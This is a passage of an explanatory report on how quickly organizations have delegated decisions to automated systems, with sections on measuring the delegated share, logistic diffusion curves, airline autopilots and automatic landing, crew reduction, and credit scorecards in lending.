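# How fast organizations have handed decisions to automated systems

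## What counts as handing over a decision, and how to measure the speed

Organizations have been passing decisions to machines for about a century. Airlines let autopilots hold a course and, later, land the aircraft. Banks let credit scores determine who got loans, American mortgage lenders adopted underwriting software, and trading firms left the timing and size of orders to algorithms. Corporate security teams let software disconnect infected computers from the network. For several years the Australian government let a computer system raise debts against people who had received welfare payments. The most recent case is the AI coding agent, a program built on a large language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, sometimes without asking first.

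These handovers happened at very different speeds, and the Australian one was reversed. Comparing them requires a unit of speed and a definition of a handover that fits both a cockpit and a bank. Neither is readily available, mostly because existing figures tend to count who owns a system rather than what the owner lets it do.

### Adoption and delegation

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month, and its software scores every one. The software sends an offer if the score is very high and a refusal if it is very low, which together account for 1,000 applications. A loan officer decides the other 9,000 after looking at the score and the file.

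An organization has adopted a system if it has the system and uses it for something. It has delegated a decision if the system's output takes effect without a person first approving that particular decision. The delegated share is the fraction of decisions of a given kind that the organization delegates. This lender has adopted automated credit scoring, but its delegated share is 10%. A survey that recorded only whether lenders use automated credit scoring would not distinguish it from a competitor whose software makes every credit decision.

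The definition applies to particular decisions. A manager at the lender chose the cut-off scores once, but nobody approved the 1,000 loans and refusals one by one, so they count as delegated. A harder case is the officer who glances at the screen for two seconds and agrees with the score every time. Those decisions are not delegated, because a person formally approved each one, even if the officer adds next to nothing. Counting formal approval is a compromise, because records show signatures and clicks but hardly ever show attention. A delegated share therefore probably understates how many decisions the machine's output determines in practice.

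The share also depends on the denominator, so a figure is useless unless it states which one was used. Suppose the 1,000 automatic cases are requests for $2,000 on average and the other 9,000 average $20,000. Then the lender delegates decisions on 10% of its applications but only about 1% of the money requested ($2 million of $182 million).

Three quantities can grow separately across an industry: the number of organizations using a system, the share of their decisions it makes, and how consequential those decisions are. Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, makes a similar point about machinery, that the overall rate of change depends on the product of the spread between firms and the spread within them. If 80% of the equal-sized lenders in an industry use scoring and delegate 10% of applications to it, the industry's delegated share is 8%. If 90% later use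 it and delegate 40%, the share is 36%. Delegation would have more than quadrupled while adoption appeared close to saturation. Raising the limit on automatic loans from $5,000 to $50,000 would make the delegated decisions more consequential, but neither the adoption rate nor the delegated share would reflect this if the mix of applications left that share unchanged.

### Three modes, and the scales behind them

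For a single decision, what matters is where the person stands when the system's output takes effect. Three modes cover most arrangements.

| Mode | What happens | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | The system proposes, and a person must agree before anything happens | An officer reads the score and signs the offer |
| Supervised action | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in | Offers go out automatically; an officer watching the queue can stop one |
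| Unsupervised action | The system acts and nobody watches the individual decision | Offers go out overnight; an auditor samples them each quarter |

Delegation covers both supervised and unsupervised action.

This is a coarse version of a scale that engineers have used since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave a later version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In that version, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers alternatives at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At level 7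 it acts and then always informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

Levels 2 to 5 count as approval required, since nothing happens until a person agrees. At level 6, the action goes ahead when the veto period runs out, though nobody has agreed to it, so it counts as delegation. It is supervised action only if someone is actually at the screen. Level 7 is supervised or unsupervised depending on whether the notice arrives in time to stop anything, and levels 8 to 10 are unsupervised. Reducing ten levels to three loses detail, but the historical record would rarely support finer distinctions. A bank's files, for example, may show whether an officer signed, but seldom how many options the computer had offered. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people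 had taken the published levels.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The invented lender's software fetches every credit file and computes every score, so the first two functions are fully automatic, but the third is still manual for nine applications in ten. The lender has therefore fully adopted the software while delegating only a small share of its decisions. Broader definitions of automation blur this distinction between adoption and delegation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A lender meets that definition as soon as software calculates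 the risk estimate that a clerk used to work out by hand, even if it has not yet delegated any loan decisions.

Writers on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, have added their own scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, traces these scales back through the levels of driving automation to Sheridan and Verplank. It adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The consultant on this scale is a user whom the agent asks for advice while it runs the task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, lists another scale on which "consultant" instead describes an AI that takes a substantive part only when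 a human calls on it.

Their levels describe a whole working relationship, whereas the three modes apply to one decision at a time. An agent whose user is an "approver" acts alone on most steps and stops for permission on the risky ones. Here, most of its steps count as delegated and a few as approval required, and the share of steps that are delegated measures the mix.

The paper's more important claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision. If so, better systems do not by themselves raise the share of decisions delegated. Somebody has to change a setting, and the default setting may matter a lot. But this argument is about what developers can choose. The framework leaves open whether organizations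 in practice give more capable systems more freedom, and how soon.

### The logistic curve and the 10-to-90 time

Percentage points per year make a poor unit of speed. A share that goes from 2% to 12% in a year has grown sixfold, one that goes from 45% to 55% has grown by about a fifth, and one that stands at 95% cannot rise by ten points at all. The usual remedy is the logistic curve, an S-shaped path on which the odds grow at a constant rate. If p is the share at time t, then

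p/(1 − p) = exp(r(t − t₀))

The left-hand side is the odds, so a share of 50% means odds of 1 and a share of 90% means odds of 9. The growth rate r, measured per year, is the speed, and t₀ is the date when the share reaches one half. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(t − t₀), with slope r.

From this follows a measure that is easier to picture than r. At 10% the odds are 1/9 and at 90% they are 9, so between the two they must multiply by 81. If that takes T years, then exp(rT) = 81, and

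T = ln 81 / r ≈ 4.39 / r

This is the 10-to-90 time. Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, applied it to many technologies and social changes. For example, it was 31 years for the American canal network and 12 years for cars replacing horses.

In an invented example, the delegated share rises from 10% to 50% in four years. The odds go from 1/9 to 1, a factor of nine, so r = ln 9 / 4, or 0.55 a year, and the 10-to-90 time is 4.39/0.55, or eight years. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so the second half takes as long as the first. Year by year, the share is 10, 16, 25, 37, 50, 63, 75, 84 and 90%. The odds grow by a factor of 1.73 every year, while the yearly gain in the share rises from about 6 percentage points to 13 near the midpoint, then falls back to 6.

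The measure leaves out the slow beginning. Grübler points out that climbing from 1% to 50% takes about as long as climbing from 10% to 90%, so in this example the share would have taken more than four years to rise from 1% to 10%.

### Corn and coal mines

Biologists used the logistic curve to describe population growth before economists borrowed it. Two economists did the most to establish it in the study of new technology, one measuring adoption by the number of acres and the other by the number of firms.

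In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted the curve to the percentage of corn acreage that American farmers planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. In Iowa that share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Griliches described each area with three numbers: a ceiling (the level at which the share stops rising), an origin (the date at which the share passed 10% of the ceiling), and a slope, r. Iowa's origin was about 1936 and Georgia's about 1948, and Georgia's slope was about half of Iowa's.

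Griliches separated origin from slope because breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. Southern farmers had no satisfactory ones until the mid-1940s, so he saw no sense in blaming them for slow acceptance before then. Similarly, years in which no usable system existed are not evidence that an organization was reluctant to trust one.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, arrived at the logistic curve from the behaviour of companies, using twelve innovations in four industries. In the model, the fraction of holdouts that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on how many firms already have, how profitable the innovation is and how much it costs to install. With some simplification, this produces the curve. In coal, steel, railroads and brewing, it generally took more than ten years from first commercial use for all the major firms to begin using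 a new technique, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

"Begin using" describes adoption. Griliches's acreage share is closer to a delegated share, because it measures how much of the activity has changed over. A firm can take years to get from first use to full use. Mansfield examined the spread of a technique within the firm separately, in *Intrafirm Rates of Diffusion of an Innovation* (1962). Metcalfe reports a study of diesel locomotives in which, of 30 randomly chosen railroads, over 70% took more than eight years to change over fully and 10% took more than fourteen. Firms that started late tended to replace their old methods faster once they had begun.

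A lender that already owns the software can raise its delegated share from 10% to 60% in an afternoon by moving two cut-off scores, and can move them back the next day. This may be an important difference from seed and locomotives, which are physical goods. A railroad had to buy each diesel engine and do something with the steam engine it replaced. Grübler suggests that cars took about a dozen years to displace horses because that is roughly the working life of either. Because delegation can change so quickly, its path inside one organization is more likely to be a series of steps than an S-curve. Any smooth curve comes from many organizations taking their steps at different times. A logistic curve with positive r never falls, so it cannot represent a reversal.

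### When the curve misleads

The most serious problem is the ceiling, because the formula above assumes that the share is heading for 100%. If it will level off at a lower share, K, the odds become p/(K − p), and the 10-to-90 time is the time the share takes to rise from 10% to 90% of K.

Suppose a delegated share was 10% four years ago and is 30% now. With a ceiling of 100%, r is 0.34 and the 10-to-90 time is 13 years. With a ceiling of 40%, the share has gone from a quarter to three quarters of the way, so r is 0.55 and the 10-to-90 time is eight years. Six years from now, the share will be about 76% if the ceiling is 100% and just under 40% if the ceiling is 40%. An extra reading from the middle of the period would hardly have helped to tell which ceiling is right, since the two curves pass through 18% and 20% there, a difference smaller than the error in most surveys. The forecast therefore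 depends heavily on the ceiling at a stage when the data provide little evidence of what it is.

Griliches plotted the figures on logistic graph paper and varied the ceiling until the points fell roughly on a straight line, a method he called crude. The resulting ceilings ranged from 100% in Iowa to 53% in Louisiana. Each state's estimate used between six and sixteen annual observations, most of them from a process already well advanced. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) returned to the case with more recent data and better estimating techniques, which nobody can do for a handover still in progress.

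Many records of delegation consist of two or three figures from different years. Two points and an assumed ceiling fix r exactly, leaving no data to test whether the path was logistic. A 10-to-90 time calculated this way is still useful for putting unlike cases on one scale, but it is only a conversion of units and is not evidence for the curve. Even good fits deserve suspicion. Griliches's fits were excellent, but he advised taking them with a grain of salt, partly because they left out the observations nearest to zero and to the ceiling. He meant the curve as a "summary device", like an average. Four decades later, in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, Griliches (1998) recalled having been "not entirely happy" with a formulation in which change depends on time and profit does not appear.

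The saturation level can also rise. Metcalfe shows that the observed path may then look like one logistic curve stacked on another, or like no logistic curve, even when the underlying process is logistic at every moment. This seems likely with delegation, because a rule change or better software can open up a class of decisions that had been off limits.

The delegated share can also rise because the denominator has changed. Suppose the invented lender launches a small online loan that draws 10,000 applications a month, all settled by the software. Its delegated share jumps from 10% to 55% (11,000 of 20,000 applications), though the loan officers still handle the same 9,000 cases as before. The share rose because the lender added a new kind of decision that people never made, and no decision passed from a person to a machine. Using a fixed denominator, such as the same loan type and size band,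 avoids this problem where the records allow it. Pooling unlike decisions can also change the shape of the curve. As Griliches noted, a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic unless the parts develop in similar ways.

### What each kind of evidence can show

All of these calculations start from a share, and the sources for shares vary widely in quality. The order below seems right for measuring delegation, but it is a matter of judgement, and a careful survey can be better than a badly kept log.

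Transaction records are the first source to consider. If a lender's database stores the score, the outcome and the identity of any approving officer for every application, researchers can count both the automated decisions and the total. They can also recalculate the automated share by loan size or without new products. However, the database covers only one organization, often one willing to open its files, and cannot show whether an officer considered an application carefully or approved it automatically out of habit.

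Regulators' estimates cover whole markets, and a regulator can compel firms to supply data they would not volunteer. But a regulator may count more than delegated decisions. An official figure for applications that "involve automated scoring" would be 100% for the invented lender, ten times its delegated share. Definitions also change between estimates, and a growth rate calculated from two estimates with different definitions is invalid.

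Surveys of users measure adoption well but delegation poorly, because most respondents know whether their organization has a system, while far fewer know what fraction of its outputs take effect unreviewed. The people who respond may also be those most interested in automation. But with a survey, unlike with logs, researchers can ask officers how often they actually read the file before signing.

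Vendors' statements rank last as evidence of how much customers have automated. A company that sells scoring software has an incentive to quote its most automated customer, to write "up to 80%", and to describe what the product can do in a way that readers will mistake for what customers do with it. However, a product announcement is often the best evidence of when customers could first switch a feature on, and that date is needed to tell whether the feature became available late or customers were slow to accept it.

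## Autopilots and automatic landing in airliners

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to keep it on a path that the pilots have chosen. Airlines have used autopilots since the early 1930s, making them one of the longest-running examples of people letting a machine act without approving each action. Some of the evidence on their use is unusually good because flight recorders can log whether the autopilot is on. Autopilots fly nearly all of the cruise, but pilots make every take-off and nearly every landing by hand.

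An autopilot makes small corrections continually, so counting its individual decisions would be pointless. It is more practical to measure the share of flight time it spends steering and the share of landings it performs.

### From holding a heading to flying a route

The first task pilots handed to a machine was holding the aircraft level and on a compass heading. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it, and Lawrence Sperry developed a device that used the difference to move the controls. Historic Wings (2012) dates its first successful test to 30 August 1913, at Hammondsport, New York, with a US Navy pilot taking part. On 18 June 1914 Sperry, then 21, demonstrated it to a crowd in Paris by flying with both hands in the air (*Controlling Aircraft*, 2024).

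Airlines did not start using the device until nearly two decades later. Eastern Air Transport made the first commercial installation in a Curtiss Condor, and *Time* magazine reported on a flight in it over Newark. Guests walked forward one at a time, which shifted the aircraft's balance, and found the pilot sitting with his legs crossed and his hands clasped behind his head. The flight probably took place in late 1931 or early 1932, since *An Automatic Pilot* (Klemin, 1932) discussed the airline and the device in the April issue of *Scientific American*. The airline was embarrassed because a newspaper had revealed its plans before it had asked the Department of Commerce for permission.

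The Condor's pilot shared the work with the autopilot much as pilots do today. The pilot took off, set a compass direction, engaged the device with a clutch, turned to the weather maps and radio reports, and took over again to land. The magazine argued that the device was useful because it did not tire, while a pilot could make about 50 corrections a minute at the start of a flight but only about 20 after a long spell.

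An aircraft that only holds a heading drifts with the wind. Radio beams gave the autopilot a line over the ground to follow. In 1937 two US Army captains, Carl Crane and G.V. Holloman, used radio beacons to bring an aircraft all the way down to the runway. In the late 1940s airlines began fitting couplers, which feed a radio beam's signal into the autopilot. The first jet airliners, around 1960, generally had them.

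The flight management computer stores the whole route, works out where the aircraft is, and directs the autopilot from one point to the next. Research aircraft flew computed routes in the 1970s, and the computer entered airline service on the Boeing 767 in 1982. Pilots now rarely navigate any other way. NASA researchers questioned 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots for a study published in 2014, and none said they ever navigated by radio beacons alone to stay in practice.

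| Function | First demonstration | First airline use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding level and on a heading | 1913 | About 1932 | By 1980 at the latest |
| Following radio beams | 1937 | Late 1940s | About 1960 |
| Following a stored route | 1970s | 1982 | 1990s |
| Landing | 1937 | 1965 (final seconds), 1968 (whole landing) | Only in poor visibility |

The dates in the two middle rows are approximate. They are based more on evidence of adoption, meaning the equipment aircraft carried, than on how often pilots switched it on.

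### How much of a flight the autopilot flies

The most quoted figure for the share of flight time that airline pilots hand over to automated systems is 90%. It appears in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Senior FAA officials gave the auditors this estimate but added that no industry-wide analysis supported it. The FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand, and only two of the nine airlines that the auditors picked at random analysed their own data on autopilot use.

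Between 1978 and 1980, a NASA programme collected flight-recorder data from airliners in ordinary passenger service, mainly to study loads on the airframe. *The NASA Digital VGH Program* (Crabill, 1989) reports that the autopilot was on about 92% of the time on one airline's Boeing 747-100s, over 442 flights and 1,689 hours. On Boeing 727-200s, which flew shorter routes, it was on only about 56% of the time, over 223 hours.

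The 727's shorter flights explain only part of that gap. Take-off, the first climb and the landing take up a larger share of a shorter flight, but the 727 crews also seem to have spent more minutes flying by hand. The 747 flights averaged 3.8 hours, so 8% by hand comes to about 18 minutes a flight. The 727 flights averaged 1.8 hours, so 44% comes to about 47 minutes. If the monitored hours were typical, the 727 crews flew by hand for more than twice as long on flights about half the length. The recordings do not show whether the reason was an older autopilot, busier airspace or the crews' habits.

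Pilots of larger airliners now fly by hand for three to six minutes a flight, according to *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated* (Rice and Winter, 2019). The delegated share would then be 94 to 97% on a flight as long as the average 727 flight in the NASA data. Going from 56% to that level in 40 years corresponds to a 10-to-90 time of roughly 50 to 70 years. Using the FAA's 90% for 2015 instead gives about 80 years. These rough conversions compare different aircraft and kinds of evidence, and they assume a ceiling of 100%, but they suggest a very slow handover on short routes. On long routes the share was above 90% by 1980, at most 48 years after the Condor, though nobody seems to have recorded how it rose.

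The FAA does not generally require pilots to use automation, partly because aircraft capabilities vary so much. But changes to the airspace have encouraged pilots to use it. Above 29,000 feet, regulators cut the required vertical distance between aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000, and airlines require their pilots to use the autopilot to maintain it. By the time of the audit, the FAA had also introduced more than 1,550 procedures that rely on automated navigation to fly precise paths. Seven of the ten busiest American airports significantly increased the number of such arrivals between 2010 and 2013. Airlines that want the shorter routes and fuel savings these procedures offer therefore have a reason to use automation, even if their pilots would rather fly by hand.

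Two of the nine airlines in the audit had policies that discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

### Why the autopilot has a minimum height

American pilots may not use the autopilot below 500 feet during take-off and initial climb, unless the aircraft's manual gives a lower height and the FAA has approved it. The FAA set up a standard authorization for lower heights in February 2014. In cruise, the minimum height for using the autopilot has traditionally been 500 feet above the ground or twice the height the aircraft would lose if the autopilot malfunctioned, whichever is greater.

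The reasoning, as the second rule shows, is that a faulty autopilot can push the nose down, and the pilots need enough height to have time to notice, disconnect it and recover. The FAA also requires a control that disconnects the autopilot quickly.

All of this assumes that pilots supervise the autopilot. Steering is delegated, since no pilot approves each movement of the controls, but two pilots sit within reach and are supposed to be watching. A minimum height for using the autopilot in effect limits delegation to the parts of the flight where a person could still step in effectively.

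### Automatic landing

In an automatic landing, the autopilot controls the aircraft all the way to the ground. The hardest part to automate is the flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose just above the runway to slow its descent. On 10 June 1965, a Hawker Siddeley Trident of British European Airways landed at Heathrow with 80 passengers, the first on a scheduled flight to experience an automatic flare. Britain's Air Registration Board had approved the system only a week earlier, on 3 June, according to *Ear-to-ground* (1965). The longer delay came before approval, since Air & Space Magazine's *The First Autolanding* dates the US Army's work at Wright Field to 23 August 1937, nearly 28 years before the Trident's flight.

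In 1968, a Caravelle of the French airline Air Inter made the first fully automatic landing with passengers in low visibility, at Orly, according to Airbus' training slides *ICAO WACAF Workshop LVO* (2019). The slides divide instrument approaches into three categories by visibility and decision height, the height at which pilots must break off the approach unless they can see enough to land. The mildest category has a decision height of 200 feet or more and requires at least 550 metres of visibility along the runway. The third has a decision height below 100 feet or none at all, and requires Airbus aircraft to land automatically.

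Within the third category, the minimum runway visibility depends on whether the system can complete the landing after a fault. A "fail-passive" system disconnects and leaves the landing to the crew, who may have to land by eye, so the minimum is 125 metres. A "fail-operational" system has enough redundancy to complete the landing, so the minimum is 75 metres.

Automatic landing systems have handled the most difficult landings for more than half a century. Yet pilots use them for less than 1% of landings, according to *Autopilot*, an article by Hammond, a former pilot, for the British pilots' union BALPA. Hammond gives no data for the figure, and a pilots' union has an interest in stressing how much its members do. The order of magnitude is probably right, since the Inspector General's auditors also say that pilots mainly take off and land manually, but calculations should not treat the figure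 as a measurement.

Hammond gives several reasons why so few landings are automatic. Most airports lack the necessary ground equipment or do not need it, and the system is useful mainly in fog. Air traffic controllers prefer to avoid automatic landings because they require more space between aircraft, which reduces the number that can land. The extra spacing protects the radio beam, which another aircraft or a vehicle near the antenna can distort. Hammond also considers an automatic landing more work in many respects than a manual one, with pages of procedure that pilots must rehearse in a simulator every year.

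The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, requires automatic landing to be no less safe than manual landing, however rarely airlines use it. Manufacturers may not discount the probability of a failure by the proportion of landings that are automatic. A system that caused accidents ten times as often as pilots do would fail this requirement even if airlines used it for only 1% of landings, which would raise the overall landing-accident rate by just 9%. Manufacturers need a great many flights to meet the requirement because weight, balance, wind, altitude and the slope of the runway all affect the tuning, as Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) explains.

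Airlines rarely use automatic landing because they seldom need it, not because they have been slow to adopt it. They bought it to keep flying in fog, when pilots cannot land by hand, and they use it for little else. In good weather it doesn't let them fly with fewer pilots, since both are already on board, and it reduces runway capacity.

Cameras could remove some of the obstacles to automatic landing. Airbus (2026) is developing a system that uses on-board cameras and AI to recognise the runway, so it would not need the radio beam. The company began this work in 2018 and planned to finish its latest project with an automated gate-to-gate flight of an A350 test aircraft. In June 2026, however, it described the camera-based landing system as still in research and far from certification. If the system succeeds, it would make automatic landing possible at more airports and might allow closer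 spacing between aircraft, but it would not give crews a reason to use it on a clear day.

Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, is designed for emergencies in which nobody on board can fly. When a passenger presses a button, or the system detects that the pilot may be incapacitated, it chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure and landed itself near Denver. The two pilots on board were conscious and chose to leave the system engaged while they monitored it.

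### Skill loss and poor monitoring

Supervised action works only if the supervisors are paying attention and can still do the job themselves. Aviation regulators have worried about both conditions since at least the 1990s.

In a 2014 NASA study, researchers tested the skills of 16 pilots in a 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. A second pilot carried out instructions but, unlike a colleague on a real flight, offered no advice and pointed out no errors. The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills, although few of them practised with all the aids off. With the autopilot off, they seldom strayed from the course, though they sometimes missed an assigned speed or altitude.

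The pilots' thinking skills had held up much less well. Without the flight management computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. The researchers then introduced instrument faults and switched off the warnings that normally signal them. When an altimeter began to lag, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings went wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning came on.

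About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight took up 20% of the time with full automation and 7% when the pilots flew with neither autopilot nor guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors when the computer was unavailable (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that people keep a skill by following along while a machine does the task. But a correlation across 16 volunteers is weak evidence of cause, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation. The test was also harder than airline flying because the warnings were disabled and the colleague stayed silent.

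In 2010, the Flight Safety Foundation published a study in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew manoeuvres using only basic instruments. According to the Office of Inspector General, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the FAA's standard of 4. Four in five had said that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, so either that practice did not preserve the skills tested or they overestimated how much of it they did.

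The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 and found monitoring errors by pilots in 31 of them. Having a second person in the cockpit therefore does not guarantee that anyone notices a problem. The review does not show how often monitoring prevents accidents, because it covered only flights that ended in one.

The best-known recent example is Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit the ground short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three people. The crew was landing by hand in clear weather but believed that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was maintaining their speed. It was not, because of the mode they had put it in, and they noticed the falling speed too late to climb away.

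The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of the FAA and the aviation industry, produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations that September. It identified weaknesses in pilots' manual flying, awareness of speed and altitude, and reliance on automation. It also credited automated flight systems with contributing significantly to the lowest accident rate in commercial aviation history. Automation can prevent many accidents while making pilots worse at handling the few that remain. A regulator that pushed airlines back towards manual flying could easily make flying less safe overall.

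This may be why the FAA chose training over restrictions. In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. In November it published a rule that added simulator training in manually flown arrivals and departures, flight close to the stall, and recovery from stalls and bounced landings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

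The Inspector General's auditors found that in early 2016 the FAA still did not know whether its alert had led to any more hand-flying. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. The auditors asked for a way for airlines to measure how well a pilot monitors. The FAA agreed to define the monitoring pilot's duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. FAA inspectors had told the auditors that they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the pilots' spoken call-outs. The same difficulty arises wherever a person's job is to watch a reliable machine, including when programmers approve an AI agent's requests by habit.

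### From five crew members to two

Automation also left fewer people on the flight deck to monitor the systems. Around 1950 an airliner crossing an ocean could have five people there: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Airlines stopped using radio operators first, as voice radio replaced Morse code. Navigators followed, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, when Doppler radar and then inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations, could do their work.

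There was a long labour dispute over the flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electrical supply and hydraulics. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 already flew with two pilots, but the main American pilots' union wanted a third crew member on the new generation of larger jets. A task force appointed by President Reagan concluded in July 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the Boeing 757, the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310, and that safety did not justify adding a third person. The 747 had carried a flight engineer since 1970, but the 747-400, introduced in 1989, did not have one.

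Cutting a crew position is much harder to reverse than switching on an autopilot. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot in a second, but a cockpit built without an engineer's panel has no job for an engineer. The change also required new aircraft, and airlines kept their three-person jets in service for decades.

### One pilot in the cruise

Crews on large airliners have not shrunk below two pilots. European rules require two pilots on all turbojets and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, and allow single-pilot flights only on certain turboprops.

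Manufacturers have asked EASA to consider a partial exception to two-pilot operation, known as extended minimum-crew operations. One pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other slept, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the idea for the regulator in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

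The proposal would extend a practice already allowed in Europe. Pilots there may take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit while a colleague flies, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The proposal would lengthen the solo period to 120 to 150 minutes. That period could begin only after a briefing between the pilots, with the autopilot engaged, no serious faults and no bad weather expected. If any of those conditions changed, the pilot at the controls would have to wake the other one.

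That moment was a weak point in the experiments. Crews that had to cut a rest period short reported trouble working as a team again, partly because one pilot had just woken up and had been out of touch with the flight for so long. Most participants in the failure tests also found it hard to wait out the recovery period, and several called a fixed wait unrealistic. The simulator tests did not find that grogginess harmed performance, but they had few participants, and earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

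EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, the project could not sufficiently demonstrate a level of safety equal to that of two pilots. Its main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after sleep, detecting an incapacitated pilot, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and toilet breaks for a lone pilot.

The finding is that proof of safety was missing, which does not establish that the arrangement would be more dangerous. Some of the proof was missing because manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues enough detail to estimate how well the systems meant to support a lone pilot would work. In 1981 the American task force had asked whether safety justified adding a third person, whereas EASA asked whether anyone could show that removing the second would do no harm. EASA's test is harder to pass, particularly when two-pilot flying is already so safe that a simulator study could hardly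 detect a small difference.

EASA has since directed its rulemaking towards better cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. Gilbert's trade-press article, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, described this shift as a pause. The agency has not ruled out returning to the idea in the longer term, once a "smart cockpit" can monitor a pilot's alertness and take over more of the workload. The new systems would first have to be proven on ordinary flights, with both pilots awake.

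## Credit scores in consumer and small-business lending

Lending decisions are easier to count than an autopilot's corrections because a loan application normally ends in an approval or a refusal. Lenders can use a credit score, a number that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, to inform that decision or to make it automatically. American lenders have scored consumers since the late 1950s, and large banks began scoring small businesses in the mid-1990s. A survey of those banks recorded when each one started and, unusually, whether it approved or refused loans based on the score alone.

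### How a scorecard works

To build a scorecard, an analyst sorts old loans with known outcomes into good and bad, where bad usually means that the borrower defaulted or fell behind. The analyst then looks for characteristics that separate the two groups. *Small Business Credit Scoring and Credit Availability* (Berger and Frame, 2005) reports that analysts building the first small-business scorecards considered as many as 50 or 60 variables but kept only 8 to 12, because so many overlapped.

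A common statistical method, logistic regression, gives each characteristic a weight, and the weights add up to the logarithm of the odds of repayment. Rescaling turns them into whole numbers of points. In the invented scorecard below, a score of 100 means 20 good loans for every bad one, and every 20 points double the odds:

odds = 20 × 2^((score − 100)/20)

On this scale the analyst multiplies each weight by 20/ln 2, or about 28.9, so a weight of 0.87 becomes 25 points.

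| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 50. One: 25. Two or more: 0 |
| Share of credit limits in use | Under 30%: 40. From 30 to 70%: 25. Over 70%: 5 |
| Age of oldest credit account | Ten years or more: 30. Three to nine years: 20. Under three years: 5 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | None or one: 20. Two or more: 10 |

The total is only an estimate, and the lender must decide how to use it. The economists Lieli and White describe the simplest arrangement, in which the lender grants credit to everyone above a fixed cut-off and refuses everyone below it. *Small Business Loans, Small Banks and a Big Change in Technology* (Feldman 1997) describes an alternative with two cut-offs, in which a human underwriter reviews applicants who score between them.

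Suppose a good loan earns the lender $300 and a bad one loses $3,000. The lender breaks even at odds of 10 good loans to 1 bad, which is a score of 80, so it refuses everyone below that. It approves everyone with 110 or more without review, because even at 110, where about 3.4% of loans go bad, an officer who spotted every bad loan would save the lender only about $100 per application. Applications with scores from 80 to 109 go to a loan officer.

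An applicant with no late payments, low card balances, a 12-year-old account and no recent applications scores 140, and the offer goes out automatically. Someone with one late payment, half of their credit limits in use, a five-year-old account and one recent application scores 90. The odds are about 14 to 1, and an officer decides. A third applicant with two late payments, 80% of their limits in use, a 12-year-old account and three recent applications scores 45. The odds are about 3 to 1, so the software sends a refusal.

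Better prediction or more expensive officers would make a narrower middle band profitable, and so a larger delegated share.

### From consumer loans to business loans

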